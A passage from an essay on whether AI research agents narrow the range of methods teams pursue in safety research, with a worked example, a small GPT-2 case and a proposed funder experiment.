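Suppose ten teams each choose one of five methods. If they choose at random, they will try about 4.5 different methods on average. If they all follow an agent that recommends one method 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time, they will try about 2.6. If the agent also speeds up research enough for each team to make three such choices, the average rises to about 4.1. Faster research can therefore make up for much of the narrowing, but most of the work would still go to the recommended method. Teams without the agent wouldn't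 choose at random either, so the real loss of variety could be smaller.

The GPT-2 experiment shows both effects on a small scale. Its author, who is not a professional researcher or developer, used AI to write all the code and to find and summarise earlier research. AI let one more person test a method and publish a negative result, but many others were already studying that method.

A funder could test directly whether agents narrow the choice of methods by asking comparable teams to propose projects on the same safety problem, half with an agent's help and half without, and comparing how many distinct methods each group proposes. The funder should also record which projects the teams finish, because an agent might suggest a narrower range of ideas but help people complete unusual projects they would otherwise have abandoned.
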